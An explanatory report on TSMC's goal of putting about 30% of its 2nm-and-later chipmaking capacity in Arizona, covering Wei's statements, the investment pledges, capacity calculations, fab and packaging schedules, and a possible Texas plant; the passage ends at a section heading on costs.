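# TSMC's goal of putting about 30% of its 2nm and more advanced capacity in Arizona

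## What TSMC pledged and what C.C. Wei said

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning that it manufactures chips other companies design. In April 2025 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that around 30% of its capacity for "2nm" and later chips, its most advanced generations, would be in Arizona once TSMC had completed a US$165 billion expansion in the United States. TSMC brings new generations into production in Taiwan first, and China claims Taiwan as its territory, so governments and chip buyers care how much of this capacity is built elsewhere. Wei's 30% figure was for the US$165 billion plan. The plan has since grown to US$265 billion, and he did not give a new percentage when he announced the increase.

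### Fabs, wafers and nodes

In a press release of 4 March 2025, TSMC (2025) named Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm among the American companies it serves. Nvidia and AMD design many of the accelerators that train and run AI models in data centres. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report with transcript for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

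A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which holds many copies of a chip. A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it has the equipment to process, usually per month. Actual output can be lower, especially in a new fab whose engineers are still learning to run the line. TSMC numbers its Arizona fabs starting from one.

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Names such as "3nm" and "2nm" are labels, and no particular part of a 2nm chip has to be two nanometres wide. From older to newer, the relevant TSMC nodes are N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. Only N2 and its successors count towards the 30%. The first Arizona fab makes N4 chips and the second will make N3 chips, so neither adds to the Arizona share as Wei defined it. N2 went into volume production (regular manufacture for customers) in the fourth quarter of 2025, and a year later it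 accounted for only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

After the wafers are made, AI accelerators usually need advanced packaging, which joins several chips, often including memory, into one finished part. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is called CoWoS. The American plans include both fabs and packaging plants because chips made in a region without packaging plants have to be finished elsewhere.

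### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC chose Arizona for its first advanced American plant in 2020, initially committing $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). The company has since raised that commitment four times, to more than twenty times the original amount.

| Date | Total pledge | What the step added |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | The first Arizona fab |
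| 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab |
| 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research and development centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Several more fabs for 2nm and later nodes, and more packaging plants |

The 30% goal rests on the expansion TSMC announced in March 2025. The company added $100 billion to the $65 billion it was already investing in Phoenix and raised the planned number of Arizona fabs from three to six. The plan also included its first packaging plants in the United States, which it said would "complete the domestic AI supply chain". In its press release, TSMC forecast 40,000 construction jobs over four years and more than $200 billion of indirect output over a decade, but gave no opening dates, wafer numbers or share of its worldwide capacity for the plants. It also worded its commitments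 tentatively, writing that it "intends" to expand and that the total "is expected to reach" $165 billion.

### The statement of 17 April 2025

Six weeks later, Wei gave a figure in his prepared remarks on TSMC's quarterly earnings call. According to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he said that "around 30% of our two nanometer and more advanced capacity" would be in Arizona after completion. He said this would create an "independent leading edge semiconductor manufacturing cluster" in the United States, bring greater economies of scale, and help a more complete supply chain develop around the fabs.

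The 30% figure applies "after completion" of a six-fab plan, and it has no deadline because nobody has said when the sixth fab will be complete. In the same remarks, Wei said the first fab was already in volume production and the building for the second was finished. Construction of the third and fourth, for N2 and A16, would begin later in 2025 if the necessary permits arrived. The fifth and sixth would use still more advanced nodes, but he gave no dates for them, saying only that construction and ramp-up would depend on customers' demand. Some later accounts treat the 30% as a target for a particular year, but Wei's statement does not support this.

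The meaning of "independent" is less clear. Wei's next sentence concerns scale and suppliers, which suggests he meant a site large enough to support its own supply chain, rather than just one or two fabs. He did not say in the statement that the Arizona cluster could keep producing if Taiwan could not, which would be a stronger sense of the word. He also said the expansion would let TSMC build up to a "Gigafab cluster" in Arizona, using the company's name for its largest production sites.

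Wei said TSMC bases all its decisions to build abroad on its customers' needs, because they "value some geographic flexibility", and on a necessary level of government support. He credited the Arizona plan to collaboration with leading American customers and with federal, state and city governments. He also presented the plan as a way to maximise value for shareholders.

The circumstances probably mattered as well. News reports had linked TSMC to a possible role in a competitor's operations, and directly before giving the 30% figure, Wei denied that TSMC was discussing any joint venture, technology licensing or technology transfer with other companies. The US government was also considering tariffs on semiconductors. In the first question, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan thanked Wei for clearing up the joint-venture rumours, then asked what it would take over the next two or three years to satisfy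 the administration and American customers. A large, round figure for Arizona was useful that day as a message to Washington as well as to investors, though that doesn't make it insincere.

In the same remarks, Wei announced plans for 11 wafer fabs and four advanced packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. The fabs TSMC was then planning or running in Japan and Germany were for specialty technologies, not leading-edge nodes, so under the April 2025 plans the other 70% or so of N2-and-later capacity would be in Taiwan.

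Jeff Su, TSMC's director of investor relations, opened the call with the standard warning that forward-looking statements carry significant risks and that results could differ materially. That warning applies to the 30% figure. TSMC did not promise to reach it, and gave it as a forecast of where its plan would lead if carried out.

### The figure in later calls

Wei repeated the 30% figure three months later in almost the same words, according to the official transcript, TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). The sentence was again in his prepared remarks and began with "after completion". He dropped the remark about economies of scale and suppliers but kept the reference to an independent cluster. By July 2025 construction of the third fab had begun, and Wei said that TSMC was trying to speed up both the second and the third because of demand from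 American customers. Faster construction would finish the plan sooner but need not change its size.

By October 2025 the plan had begun to change. A news report on that quarter's call, reposted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki as *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC was "preparing to upgrade our technologies faster to N2" and more advanced processes in Arizona. According to the report, he also signalled expansion beyond the $165 billion. Both changes would tend to raise Arizona's share if TSMC's plans for Taiwan stayed the same.

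In January 2026 TSMC said that it had bought a second plot of land in Arizona and planned several Gigafabs there. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the questions and answers, describes the American part of future 2nm capacity as a "significant proportion", without giving a figure, and says that Taiwan would remain the main base. This wording is weak evidence about the 30% goal, because "significant" could mean 30%, rather more or somewhat less, and a summary can easily omit a figure that a speaker gave.

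There is less to report about Arizona from the April 2026 call. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, later recalled that TSMC had "last time" forecast significantly higher capital spending for the next three years than for the past three. That forecast indicates how fast the company as a whole is building, but not how the spending is split between Taiwan and Arizona.

The largest change came on 16 July 2026, when Wei announced a further $100 billion for Arizona on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The money is for advanced packaging plants and several more wafer fabs for "2-nanometer and below technologies", the nodes that count towards the 30%. His announcement did not repeat the 30% figure or give a new one.

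Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, asked when the capacity would arrive. Wei answered that the schedule "will depend on the market situation" and that there would probably be four or more additional fabs. In reply to a follow-up question from Lin, Wei confirmed that this count included both wafer fabs (front end) and packaging plants (back end), so the number of new wafer fabs could be well below four.

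Without a new percentage, it is hard to say whether the Arizona share rose or fell that day. More 2nm fabs in Arizona raise it, but Wei said in the same passage that TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging fabs in Taiwan and would keep investing there, and more 2nm capacity in Taiwan lowers it. There is no basis for scaling the 30% up in line with the dollars, which would give nearly 50% for $265 billion. That calculation assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of N2-and-later capacity and that nothing changes in Taiwan.

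Wei's prepared remarks in October 2026, which 张 gives in full in Chinese, again contained no Arizona share, but they described expansion plans that are a reason to treat the earlier share with caution. Wei expected the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027, with several phases of fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan, already ramping up. The company had close to 20 fabs under construction worldwide and would build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years.

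On the same call, Wei confirmed for the first time that TSMC was evaluating American sites outside Arizona, including in Texas. He was also discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-plant project, on the condition that TSMC run any such factory. None of this was settled, but a plant in Texas would raise the American share of TSMC's capacity while lowering Arizona's share.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and dedicated an expanded South Campus in Phoenix. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) relays details from the company's announcement, including a 2,000-acre site, nodes from 4nm to A14, on-site advanced packaging and more than 18,000 employees. It gives no updated percentage for Arizona's share of 2nm and more advanced capacity, and describes the cost only as a "multi-hundred-billion-dollar initiative".

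### $265 billion or $365 billion

That vagueness mattered because the ceremony produced two different totals. A week earlier, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) had described the fifth fab as part of a $265 billion programme. At the ceremony, President Trump said the investment had reached $365 billion. Faisal reports that TSMC and the White House gave different figures within hours of each other. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the company told Reuters that the official total remained $265 billion and already included the $100 billion from July. Focal News, a local outlet, also covered the correction in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) and accused Trump in its headline of inflating the figure.

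Levytam's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) both attribute the announcement of another $100 billion to Wei, speaking at the ceremony, so the additional pledge may not have originated with Trump. The EconoTimes article adds that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, still listed $265 billion. EconoTimes' *Trump Breaks Ground on TSMC Arizona Expansion Tied to $365 Billion Plan* (2026), published two days after the event, suggests that the White House continued to use the $365 billion figure.

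The simplest explanation is double counting. Wei may have spoken of the additional $100 billion from July, and listeners may have added it to a total that already included it. The number of plants supports this. Faisal puts the finished site at 12 fabs and packaging plants plus a research centre, and July's four plants plus the six fabs and two packaging plants of March 2025 also make 12. This isn't proof, since Wei had said four "or more", and he could have mentioned a sum on stage that the company was not ready to confirm. But TSMC would have to spend the money, and it put the total at $265 billion.

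## What the 30% measures and how much capacity it requires

Wei's 30% is a fraction, so it depends on what TSMC builds in Taiwan as well as on what it builds in Phoenix. Let *A* stand for Arizona's monthly wafer capacity at N2 and later nodes, and *T* for TSMC's capacity at those nodes everywhere else. The Arizona share is then

*s* = *A* / (*A* + *T*)

At the end of 2026, *A* is zero because no Arizona fab makes N2 chips yet, and all of *T* is in Taiwan. A TSMC fab in Texas would also count toward *T*. It is unclear whether Elon Musk's Terafab would. Wei left the form of any partnership open, according to 张, and a plant TSMC ran for someone else might not count as TSMC's capacity.

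Neither *A* nor *T* includes N4 and N3 fabs, wherever they are, so both leave out most of what TSMC makes. In August 2026, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported that TSMC could be starting more than 260,000 2nm and 3nm wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter, with a little over 80,000 of them at 2nm. If Arizona had 30% of that 2nm volume, it would start about 24,000 wafers a month, or 9% of the total for the two nodes.

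If TSMC upgraded Arizona's N3 fab to N2, *A* would also rise without a new building. TSMC is already doing a similar conversion in Taiwan, where it is adapting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips.

### Capacity, output, revenue and demand

Many headlines gave Wei's capacity figure as a share of chips. For example, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* begins by describing the plan as 30% of N2 "output", though it later quotes Wei's sentence about capacity correctly.

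The difference between capacity and output matters most while new fabs are ramping up. If Arizona has 30 of every 100 wafers of capacity but runs at 70% of it, while the older fabs in Taiwan run at 95%, Arizona makes 21 wafers for every 66.5 made in Taiwan, or 24% of output. A lower yield (the proportion of chips that work) in Arizona could widen the gap, though Wei said in April 2025 that the first Arizona fab's yield was comparable to Taiwan's. The number of chips also depends on the product, since a wafer holds many more phone processors than large AI accelerators.

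Arizona's share of revenue could be higher than its share of output if customers pay more for wafers made there. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that manufacturing in several regions was part of the value TSMC offered, and that the company was already discussing this with major customers in pricing talks.

The 30% also does not measure how much of American demand Arizona could meet. *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* (董, 2026), a Wallstreetcn article based on a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reports that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek recently increased their 2nm bookings. All but MediaTek are American. If American companies order well over 30% of TSMC's 2nm wafers, as that list suggests, they will still depend on Taiwan for many of their wafers after Arizona reaches its share.

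### Which nodes Wei meant

Wei's prepared statement covered 2nm "and more advanced" capacity, but when he answered Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan later in the call, he spoke only of "our two nanometers capacity". In the last part of the call, Laura Chen of Citi asked when the 30% would start and whether it would also apply to advanced nodes in the longer term. When Jeff Su restated her question for Wei, he left out the timing, and Wei did not address it.

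When asked about the later nodes, Wei replied, according to MarketBeat, that TSMC planned six fabs in Arizona and that "in that six fab, the two nanometer will be a major node". He said this was what he meant by 30%. The 1.4nm generation would come afterwards, he said, and "that has not been discussed yet".

The goal can be read as covering only N2 and its close relative A16, which Wei had assigned to the third and fourth Arizona fabs. A broader reading adds A14 and all later nodes, which brings in the fifth and sixth fabs.

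The two readings can give quite different answers. Suppose that each Arizona fab can process 25,000 wafers a month, that the third and fourth make N2 and A16, that the fifth and sixth make A14, and that Taiwan has 117,000 wafers a month of N2 and A16. The narrow share is 30%. The broad share depends on how much A14 capacity Taiwan has:

- With 50,000 wafers a month of A14 in Taiwan, Arizona's broad share is 37%.
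- With 200,000, it is 24%.

The second case looks more likely in the long run. TSMC normally starts new nodes in Taiwan, so each one tends to lower the broad share until Arizona gets it too, as TSMC now plans to do with A14. Wei said in July 2026 that A14, scheduled for volume production in 2028, would be an even larger and longer-lasting node than N2.

The broad reading is more likely to be the official goal, because it comes from a prepared text that Wei repeated almost unchanged three months later. But his answer to Chen suggests that TSMC worked out the number with 2nm in mind, and that in April 2025 it had no view on what the share would be once A14 became a large node.

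### How much 2nm capacity TSMC has

For a 30% share, the formula becomes *A* = 0.3 × (*A* + *T*), which simplifies to *A* = 3/7 × *T*, so Arizona needs capacity equal to about 43% of Taiwan's. Taking 30% of Taiwan's capacity instead, an easy mistake, would give Arizona a share of only 23%.

The monthly estimates of *T* come from analysts and the trade press, often citing unnamed industry sources. TrendForce put 2nm wafer input at 30,000 to 40,000 a month at the end of 2025 and expected nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) also used the 100,000 figure. SemiWiki gave 80,000 to 100,000 for the end of the year and noted that some estimates reached 140,000.

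The newest estimate is higher than most of these. According to 董, TSMC was aiming for 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 after customers raised their bookings by 10% to 20%. The market had previously expected 90,000 to 100,000 by then, and 110,000 to 140,000 in 2027. The 120,000 figure is a target reported by a newspaper, so it could be off by a fair amount, but it is consistent with what TSMC has said about its fabs. The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026) reports that Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, told the company's technology symposium in Silicon Valley that five 2nm fabs are ramping up in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Spread over five fabs, 120,000 wafers a month is 24,000 each, close to the 25,000 that Global Semi Research gives as the full capacity of one new phase of a 3nm fab in Taiwan.

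If Taiwan's capacity is 120,000 wafers a month, Arizona would need about 51,000 to have 30% of the combined total. If Taiwan's capacity doubled, Arizona would need about 103,000.

### How many Arizona fabs that means

There seems to be no public estimate of the capacity of a single N2 fab in Arizona. Tom's Hardware expected the whole six-fab site to reach at least 100,000 wafers a month, which averages about 17,000 per fab. If TSMC builds in Arizona as it does in Taiwan, 25,000 per fab is a better guess. Producing the 51,000 wafers would take about three fabs at 17,000 each or two at 25,000.

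These sizes suggest how much Taiwanese capacity Wei may have had in mind when he gave the 30% figure. Under the April 2025 plan, four of the six Arizona fabs were for N2 or later nodes, which gives 67,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. For that to be 30% of the total, Taiwan would need 156,000 to 233,000. This was a reasonable expectation at the time. Wccftech's *TSMC, World's Largest Contract Chipmaker & NVIDIA AI Supplier, Could Boost Output* relayed a forecast, made before 2nm production had begun, of 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027.

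The narrow reading implies much less capacity in Taiwan. Two Arizona fabs would have capacity for 33,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, which is 30% of the combined total only if Taiwan has capacity for 78,000 to 117,000. By the newest estimate, Taiwan will pass 117,000 at the end of 2026, before either Arizona fab has started N2 production.

### A moving target

Hou's talk included a growth rate of 70% a year for 2nm capacity from 2026 to 2028. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, the rate covers 2nm and A16 together, so any A14 capacity is additional. On the July 2026 earnings call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked whether this rate, and a slower one for older nodes, still held. Wei seemed not to remember that TSMC had published them, but replied, according to TSMC's transcript, that it "now is bigger" and declined to elaborate.

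At 70% growth a year, capacity would rise about 2.9-fold in two years, from 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to roughly 350,000 at the end of 2028. The result is lower if TSMC's rate refers to capacity over a whole year. Much of the 2nm capacity arrived late in 2026, so the average for that year was probably nearer 78,000 a month, and growth from that base gives about 260,000 by the end of 2028. Wei forecast in October that annual N2-family capacity would more than double in 2027, which implies at least 190,000 a month at the end of that year if capacity rises steadily.

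The table compares these levels with the capacity of finished Arizona fabs, at 25,000 wafers a month each. It uses four fabs for the March 2025 plan and six for the plan after July 2026. The six is a guess that two of the "four or more" additional plants are wafer fabs and the others do packaging. The dates apply only to Taiwan, since Arizona will not have four fabs running N2 or later processes by 2028.

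| Taiwan's capacity (wafers a month) | Basis | Arizona capacity needed for 30% | Share with four Arizona fabs | Share with six Arizona fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | Press estimate, end of 2026 | 51,000 | 45% | 56% |
| 190,000 | Wei's forecast of doubling, end of 2027 | 81,000 | 34% | 44% |
| 260,000 | 70% growth, lower version, end of 2028 | 111,000 | 28% | 37% |
| 350,000 | 70% growth, higher version, end of 2028 | 150,000 | 22% | 30% |

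These figures are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the size of a fab. At 17,000 wafers a month per fab, even six Arizona fabs would give only 22% in the last row. Still, the table suggests that the extra $100 billion mostly keeps Arizona's share near the original goal as Taiwan's capacity grows. That growth cuts the share from a four-fab plan from about 30% to 22%. Two more fabs bring it back to about 30% in the last row, about eight percentage points more than a plan that stopped at $165 billion.

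Taiwan's capacity may also exceed 350,000. Its building programme of 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs could alone bring it to about that level. If nine of the 13 were new wafer fabs for N2 or later, with a capacity of 25,000 each, they would add 225,000 to the 120,000 of late 2026. Some of the 13 may be for 3nm or may already be included in the 120,000, which would lower the total, but TSMC is also getting more N2 wafers out of its existing fabs, which would raise it.

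The mix of new construction also makes the goal harder to reach. Arizona starts from zero, so it needs considerably more than 30% of new capacity to reach 30% of the total. If Taiwan goes from 120,000 to 350,000 while Arizona goes from zero to 150,000, Arizona ends up with 30% of the total but needs 39% of the added capacity to get there. In October, Wei counted 13 new fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Even if every plant abroad were an N2-or-later fab in Arizona, they would be 28% to 32% of the new plants, and TSMC is also preparing a 3nm fab in Japan. Counting buildings is a crude measure of capacity, and the Phoenix site may keep growing after this round of construction. But Arizona is unlikely to reach 30% during this round unless its fabs are unusually large or many of the Taiwanese plants are for packaging.

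How fast Arizona would have to grow afterwards depends on Taiwan's capacity. If Taiwan has 350,000 wafers a month when Arizona fills its first N2 fab of 25,000, Arizona's share would be just under 7%. To reach 30% four years later with no further growth in Taiwan, Arizona would have to expand by 57% a year, to 150,000 wafers a month. If Taiwan grew by 10% a year, Arizona would have to expand by 72% a year, to about 220,000, or nearly nine fabs of that size. Holding the share is easier than reaching it, because Arizona then only has to match Taiwan's growth rate, adding three wafers of capacity for every seven that TSMC adds in Taiwan.

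## The Arizona fabs and packaging plants, and their schedule

At the end of 2026, only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs is making chips, and its N4 chips do not count towards the 30%. The first fab that will count is still under construction, and TSMC has said only that it should reach volume production by the end of the decade.

### From permit to chips

TSMC needs permits before it can build. Contractors then put up the shell and fit it with a clean room, power, gases and very pure water. Engineers install the production equipment, a stage called tool move-in, and then qualify the line by running test wafers until it consistently makes working chips. Meanwhile, customers check that their own designs come out correctly. Volume production starts only after these checks, so a finished building is weak evidence that chips will ship soon.

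TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and celebrated the arrival of the first tools in December 2022. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, roughly three and a half years after construction started.

The second fab is taking longer overall. TSMC had started construction by December 2022, and Wei said in April 2025 that the building was complete, but it then stood without production tools for well over a year. *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (TrendForce, 2025) cited institutional investors' forecast that equipment installation would be complete by the second quarter of 2026. But in July 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment move-in would begin only in the fourth quarter. By the October earnings call, engineers were installing the tools and TSMC had set volume production for the third quarter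 of 2027, according to 张.

That leaves about a year between tool move-in and volume production, half the time the first fab needed. The schedule is plausible because TSMC now has an experienced workforce in Phoenix and has made N3 chips in Taiwan since 2022, but it leaves little room for problems.

The fourth fab is the best guide to how long the permit stage takes. TSMC was applying for its permits in January 2026 and had begun preparing the site by July, so this stage took months. Still, in April 2025 Wei had hoped to start building the fab before the end of that year.

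### The fabs one by one

| Fab | Nodes | Status in early December 2026 | Volume production | Counts towards the 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | In production | Since late 2024 | No |
| Second | N3 | Tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 | No |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction, with tool move-in reported for September 2027 | By the end of the decade | Yes |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Site preparation began in 2026 | No public date | Yes |
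| Fifth | More advanced than A16, probably A14 | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | No public date | Yes |
| Sixth | More advanced than A16 | Planned | No public date | Yes |
| Fabs added in July 2026 | 2nm and later | Planned, number not settled | No public date | Yes |

The first fab already makes chips in large numbers. According to GeekRadar, Apple says the fab will produce more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. A phone or tablet can contain several of these chips, so the number of devices is smaller.

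Some recent accounts still give the second half of 2027 for the second fab, the target Wei announced in January 2026. The third quarter is a narrower version of that target.

The third fab matters most for the 30% goal this decade. Chen's date of September 2027 for its tools fits TSMC's own account better than the 2026 date that Focus Taiwan, an English-language news service, reported in January 2026. In the official transcript, TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave 2026 as the year for installing tools at the second fab and said only that construction of the third had started. Focus Taiwan seems to have confused the two fabs.

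TSMC has given no production dates for the fourth and fifth fabs, but its record allows a rough estimate. The third fab will have taken about 29 months from the start of construction in April 2025 to tool move-in, if the September date holds. The step from tools to volume production took two years at the first fab, and at the second TSMC hopes to manage it in as little as nine months. On those assumptions:

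- The third fab would reach volume production between mid-2028 and autumn 2029.
- The fourth, counting from mid-2026, would do so between autumn 2029 and the end of 2030.
- The fifth would do so between early 2030 and mid-2031.

If TSMC starts building the sixth fab at the end of 2027, which is purely a guess, volume production would start there between early 2031 and mid-2032. Wei's 30% applied "after completion" of all six fabs, so the early 2030s are about the soonest it could be fairly tested. A fab also needs time after volume production starts to install the rest of its equipment and reach full capacity.

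### Promised dates and actual ones

TSMC's record on dates in Arizona is mixed. When it announced the first fab in 2020, it aimed to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it delayed this to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but it reached volume production in late 2024. The fab also opened with N4, a better process than the 5nm one originally planned.

The second fab's schedule slipped further. In December 2022 TSMC expected production to start in 2026, but by April 2024 the date was 2028. In January 2026 Wei moved it forward to the second half of 2027, citing strong customer demand, and in October he narrowed it to the third quarter. News reports described these last two changes as an acceleration, which is accurate relative to the 2028 date, but the fab is still about a year behind its original schedule.

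TSMC's official target for the third fab has been the end of the decade since it announced the fab in 2024. Wei has said the company is trying to go faster, and tools in September 2027 would probably allow that, but TSMC has not publicly committed to an earlier year.

These changes included both delays and accelerations, and demand seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. Customers are short of chips and want Arizona capacity sooner. If that changed, the dates could slip again even without construction problems.

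The further $100 billion has no firm dates. On the July 2026 earnings call, Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked whether TSMC would spend it over three years or five. Wei again cited the market and said of a firm schedule, "we don't have it today, but we do have a plan", according to TSMC's transcript. He added that the company was trying to move as fast as possible in Arizona, as it was in Taiwan and Japan.

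### How many plants, and on what land

TSMC's web page on the Arizona project lists plans under way for six wafer fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research and development centre. The plants announced in July 2026 are additional, and four of them would bring the site to the 12 that Faisal counts.

Wei's "four or more" plants included packaging, so reports that the July pledge will pay for four more 2nm fabs overstate it. TSMC used the plural for both wafer fabs and packaging plants, so if it builds exactly four plants, there must be two of each. Arizona would then have eight wafer fabs, six of which would count towards the 30%. The numbers could be higher, since Wei said "or more". EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a range of six to more than 10 logic fabs, but a site with 12 plants, at least two of which do packaging,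 can have at most 10.

TSMC's land in Arizona would allow for growth. Evertiq puts the North and South Campuses at 2,000 acres together. The original site covers more than 1,100 acres, which implies that the second plot added about 900. The South Campus, which TSMC dedicated on 4 December 2026, appears to be on the newer land.

Wei said in January 2026 that the second plot would support the existing plan and give TSMC more flexibility, so we shouldn't count all 900 acres as room for additional fabs. Owning land is also weak evidence of when TSMC will build, since a company can hold a site for years before building on it.

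### A14 and AMD's plans

TSMC now plans to make A14 in Phoenix but has not said when. Its 2028 date for volume production is for the node as a whole.

Arizona will almost certainly start making A14 later than Taiwan. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company reserves land in Taiwan for the fast ramp of its newest node because production has to work closely with research and development. N3 went into production in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and should reach Arizona nearly five years later. For N2, the gap will be about three to four years if the estimate above for the third fab is right. A similar delay of three to five years would bring A14 to Phoenix between 2031 and 2033, slightly later than the estimate for the fifth fab. By then Taiwan should also be making A13 and A12, two improved versions of A14 planned for volume production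 in 2029.

AMD has the most specific public plans for these nodes in Arizona. GeekRadar reports that the company has already validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix and plans to make the sixth generation there on 2nm. AMD already sells sixth-generation EPYC chips, so Arizona would be a second manufacturing site for them. The company has given no date for production there, but the third fab's schedule makes 2028 about the earliest possible year. The design will be at least two years old by then, which matters less for server processors than for phone chips because data centres buy the same model for longer.

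AMD also plans to use A14 in Phoenix for future products it has not named. At the ceremony, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD expected to be among the first to use A14 and advanced packaging there. This is evidence that a large customer wants the capacity, but Su gave no order volumes, and AMD could change its plans more easily than TSMC could change a fab.

### Why packaging matters

The 30% goal covers only wafer capacity. TSMC could reach it while still sending every Arizona wafer to Asia for packaging. The United States would then depend on Asia for finished AI accelerators, and an interruption in Taiwan could delay chips made in Phoenix. The packaging plants are supposed to close this gap in the "domestic AI supply chain."

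Packaging capacity is also scarce everywhere. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's EMIB-T, a competing method, because it would take some of the load off TSMC and help the company sell more wafers.

TSMC was seeking permits for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026, and GeekRadar reports that early construction work began that year. The company did not specify in its December announcement which packaging lines would handle which chips, or when. A packaging plant is simpler to build than a wafer fab, so an estimated opening in 2028 or 2029 seems plausible.

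The plant's packaging methods are also uncertain. Trade press reports in 2025 named SoIC, which stacks chips directly on top of one another, and CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer used in CoWoS with a large rectangular panel. According to 张, TSMC was still developing CoPoS in October 2026 to control future costs. If the Arizona plant relies on CoPoS, its opening will depend on a new process as well as on construction.

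Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Peoria, just north-west of Phoenix, that may be ready earlier. In October 2024, Amkor signed a preliminary agreement under which TSMC would pay it to package and test chips from the Phoenix fabs, using methods including CoWoS. When Amkor broke ground a year later, it expected to start production in early 2028. On that schedule, the plant would open around the time the third fab might make its first N2 wafers, or somewhat before.

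Even then, the supply chain would not be fully American, because AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the package), and most of it comes from South Korea. Local packaging would still remove the trip to Taiwan, which concerns most American customers more than the memory imports do.

### The Texas proposal

TSMC's evaluation of Texas has advanced since Wei confirmed it in October. *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (謝, 2026) reports that the company applied to the state for tax relief on 23 November 2026 for a site of more than 3,200 acres in Brazos County. TSMC said the plan was not final and that it filed the documents to keep its evaluation transparent to the local community.

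Downing (2026), in *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, describes a $22.6 billion proposal, still undecided, to make 2nm or more advanced chips in Texas. The filing includes $14 billion for tools and equipment, most of it in 2030, and a shop to make the masks that carry chip patterns. Production would start in 2031, around the time the later fabs of the six-fab Arizona plan could be starting up.

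The Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, has recommended the application. GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) reports an estimated school tax saving of $354.1 million. The College Station school district still has to consider the proposal and has set a public hearing for 10 December, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026).

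Some in Arizona see Texas as a rival. *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) described further expansion in Arizona as "on the back burner". TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab less than a week later, so the phrase only makes sense if it refers to plants beyond those TSMC has already announced.

A Texas fab's effect on Arizona's 30% share depends on whether it adds to the Arizona plan or replaces part of it. If Taiwan had 350,000 wafers a month of N2-and-later capacity and Arizona had 150,000, Arizona's share would be 30%. An additional Texas fab making 25,000 wafers a month would lower that share only to 29%. If TSMC built that fab in Texas instead of Arizona, Arizona's share would fall to 25%, while the American share would stay at 30%.

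## Reasons to doubt the goal, and the replies

Doubters argue variously that TSMC cannot reach the 30% goal, that it will reach it late, and that it will pay too much to do so. High costs mostly support the last claim, since TSMC is profitable enough to build expensive fabs. Shortages of workers, permits and suppliers are reasons to expect delay, but the goal has no deadline, so "late" can only mean later than TSMC's dates for particular fabs or later than the US government wants. Taiwan's investment rules and a fall in demand are more serious threats to the goal itself, because either could leave Arizona well short of 30%.

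### How much more Arizona costs

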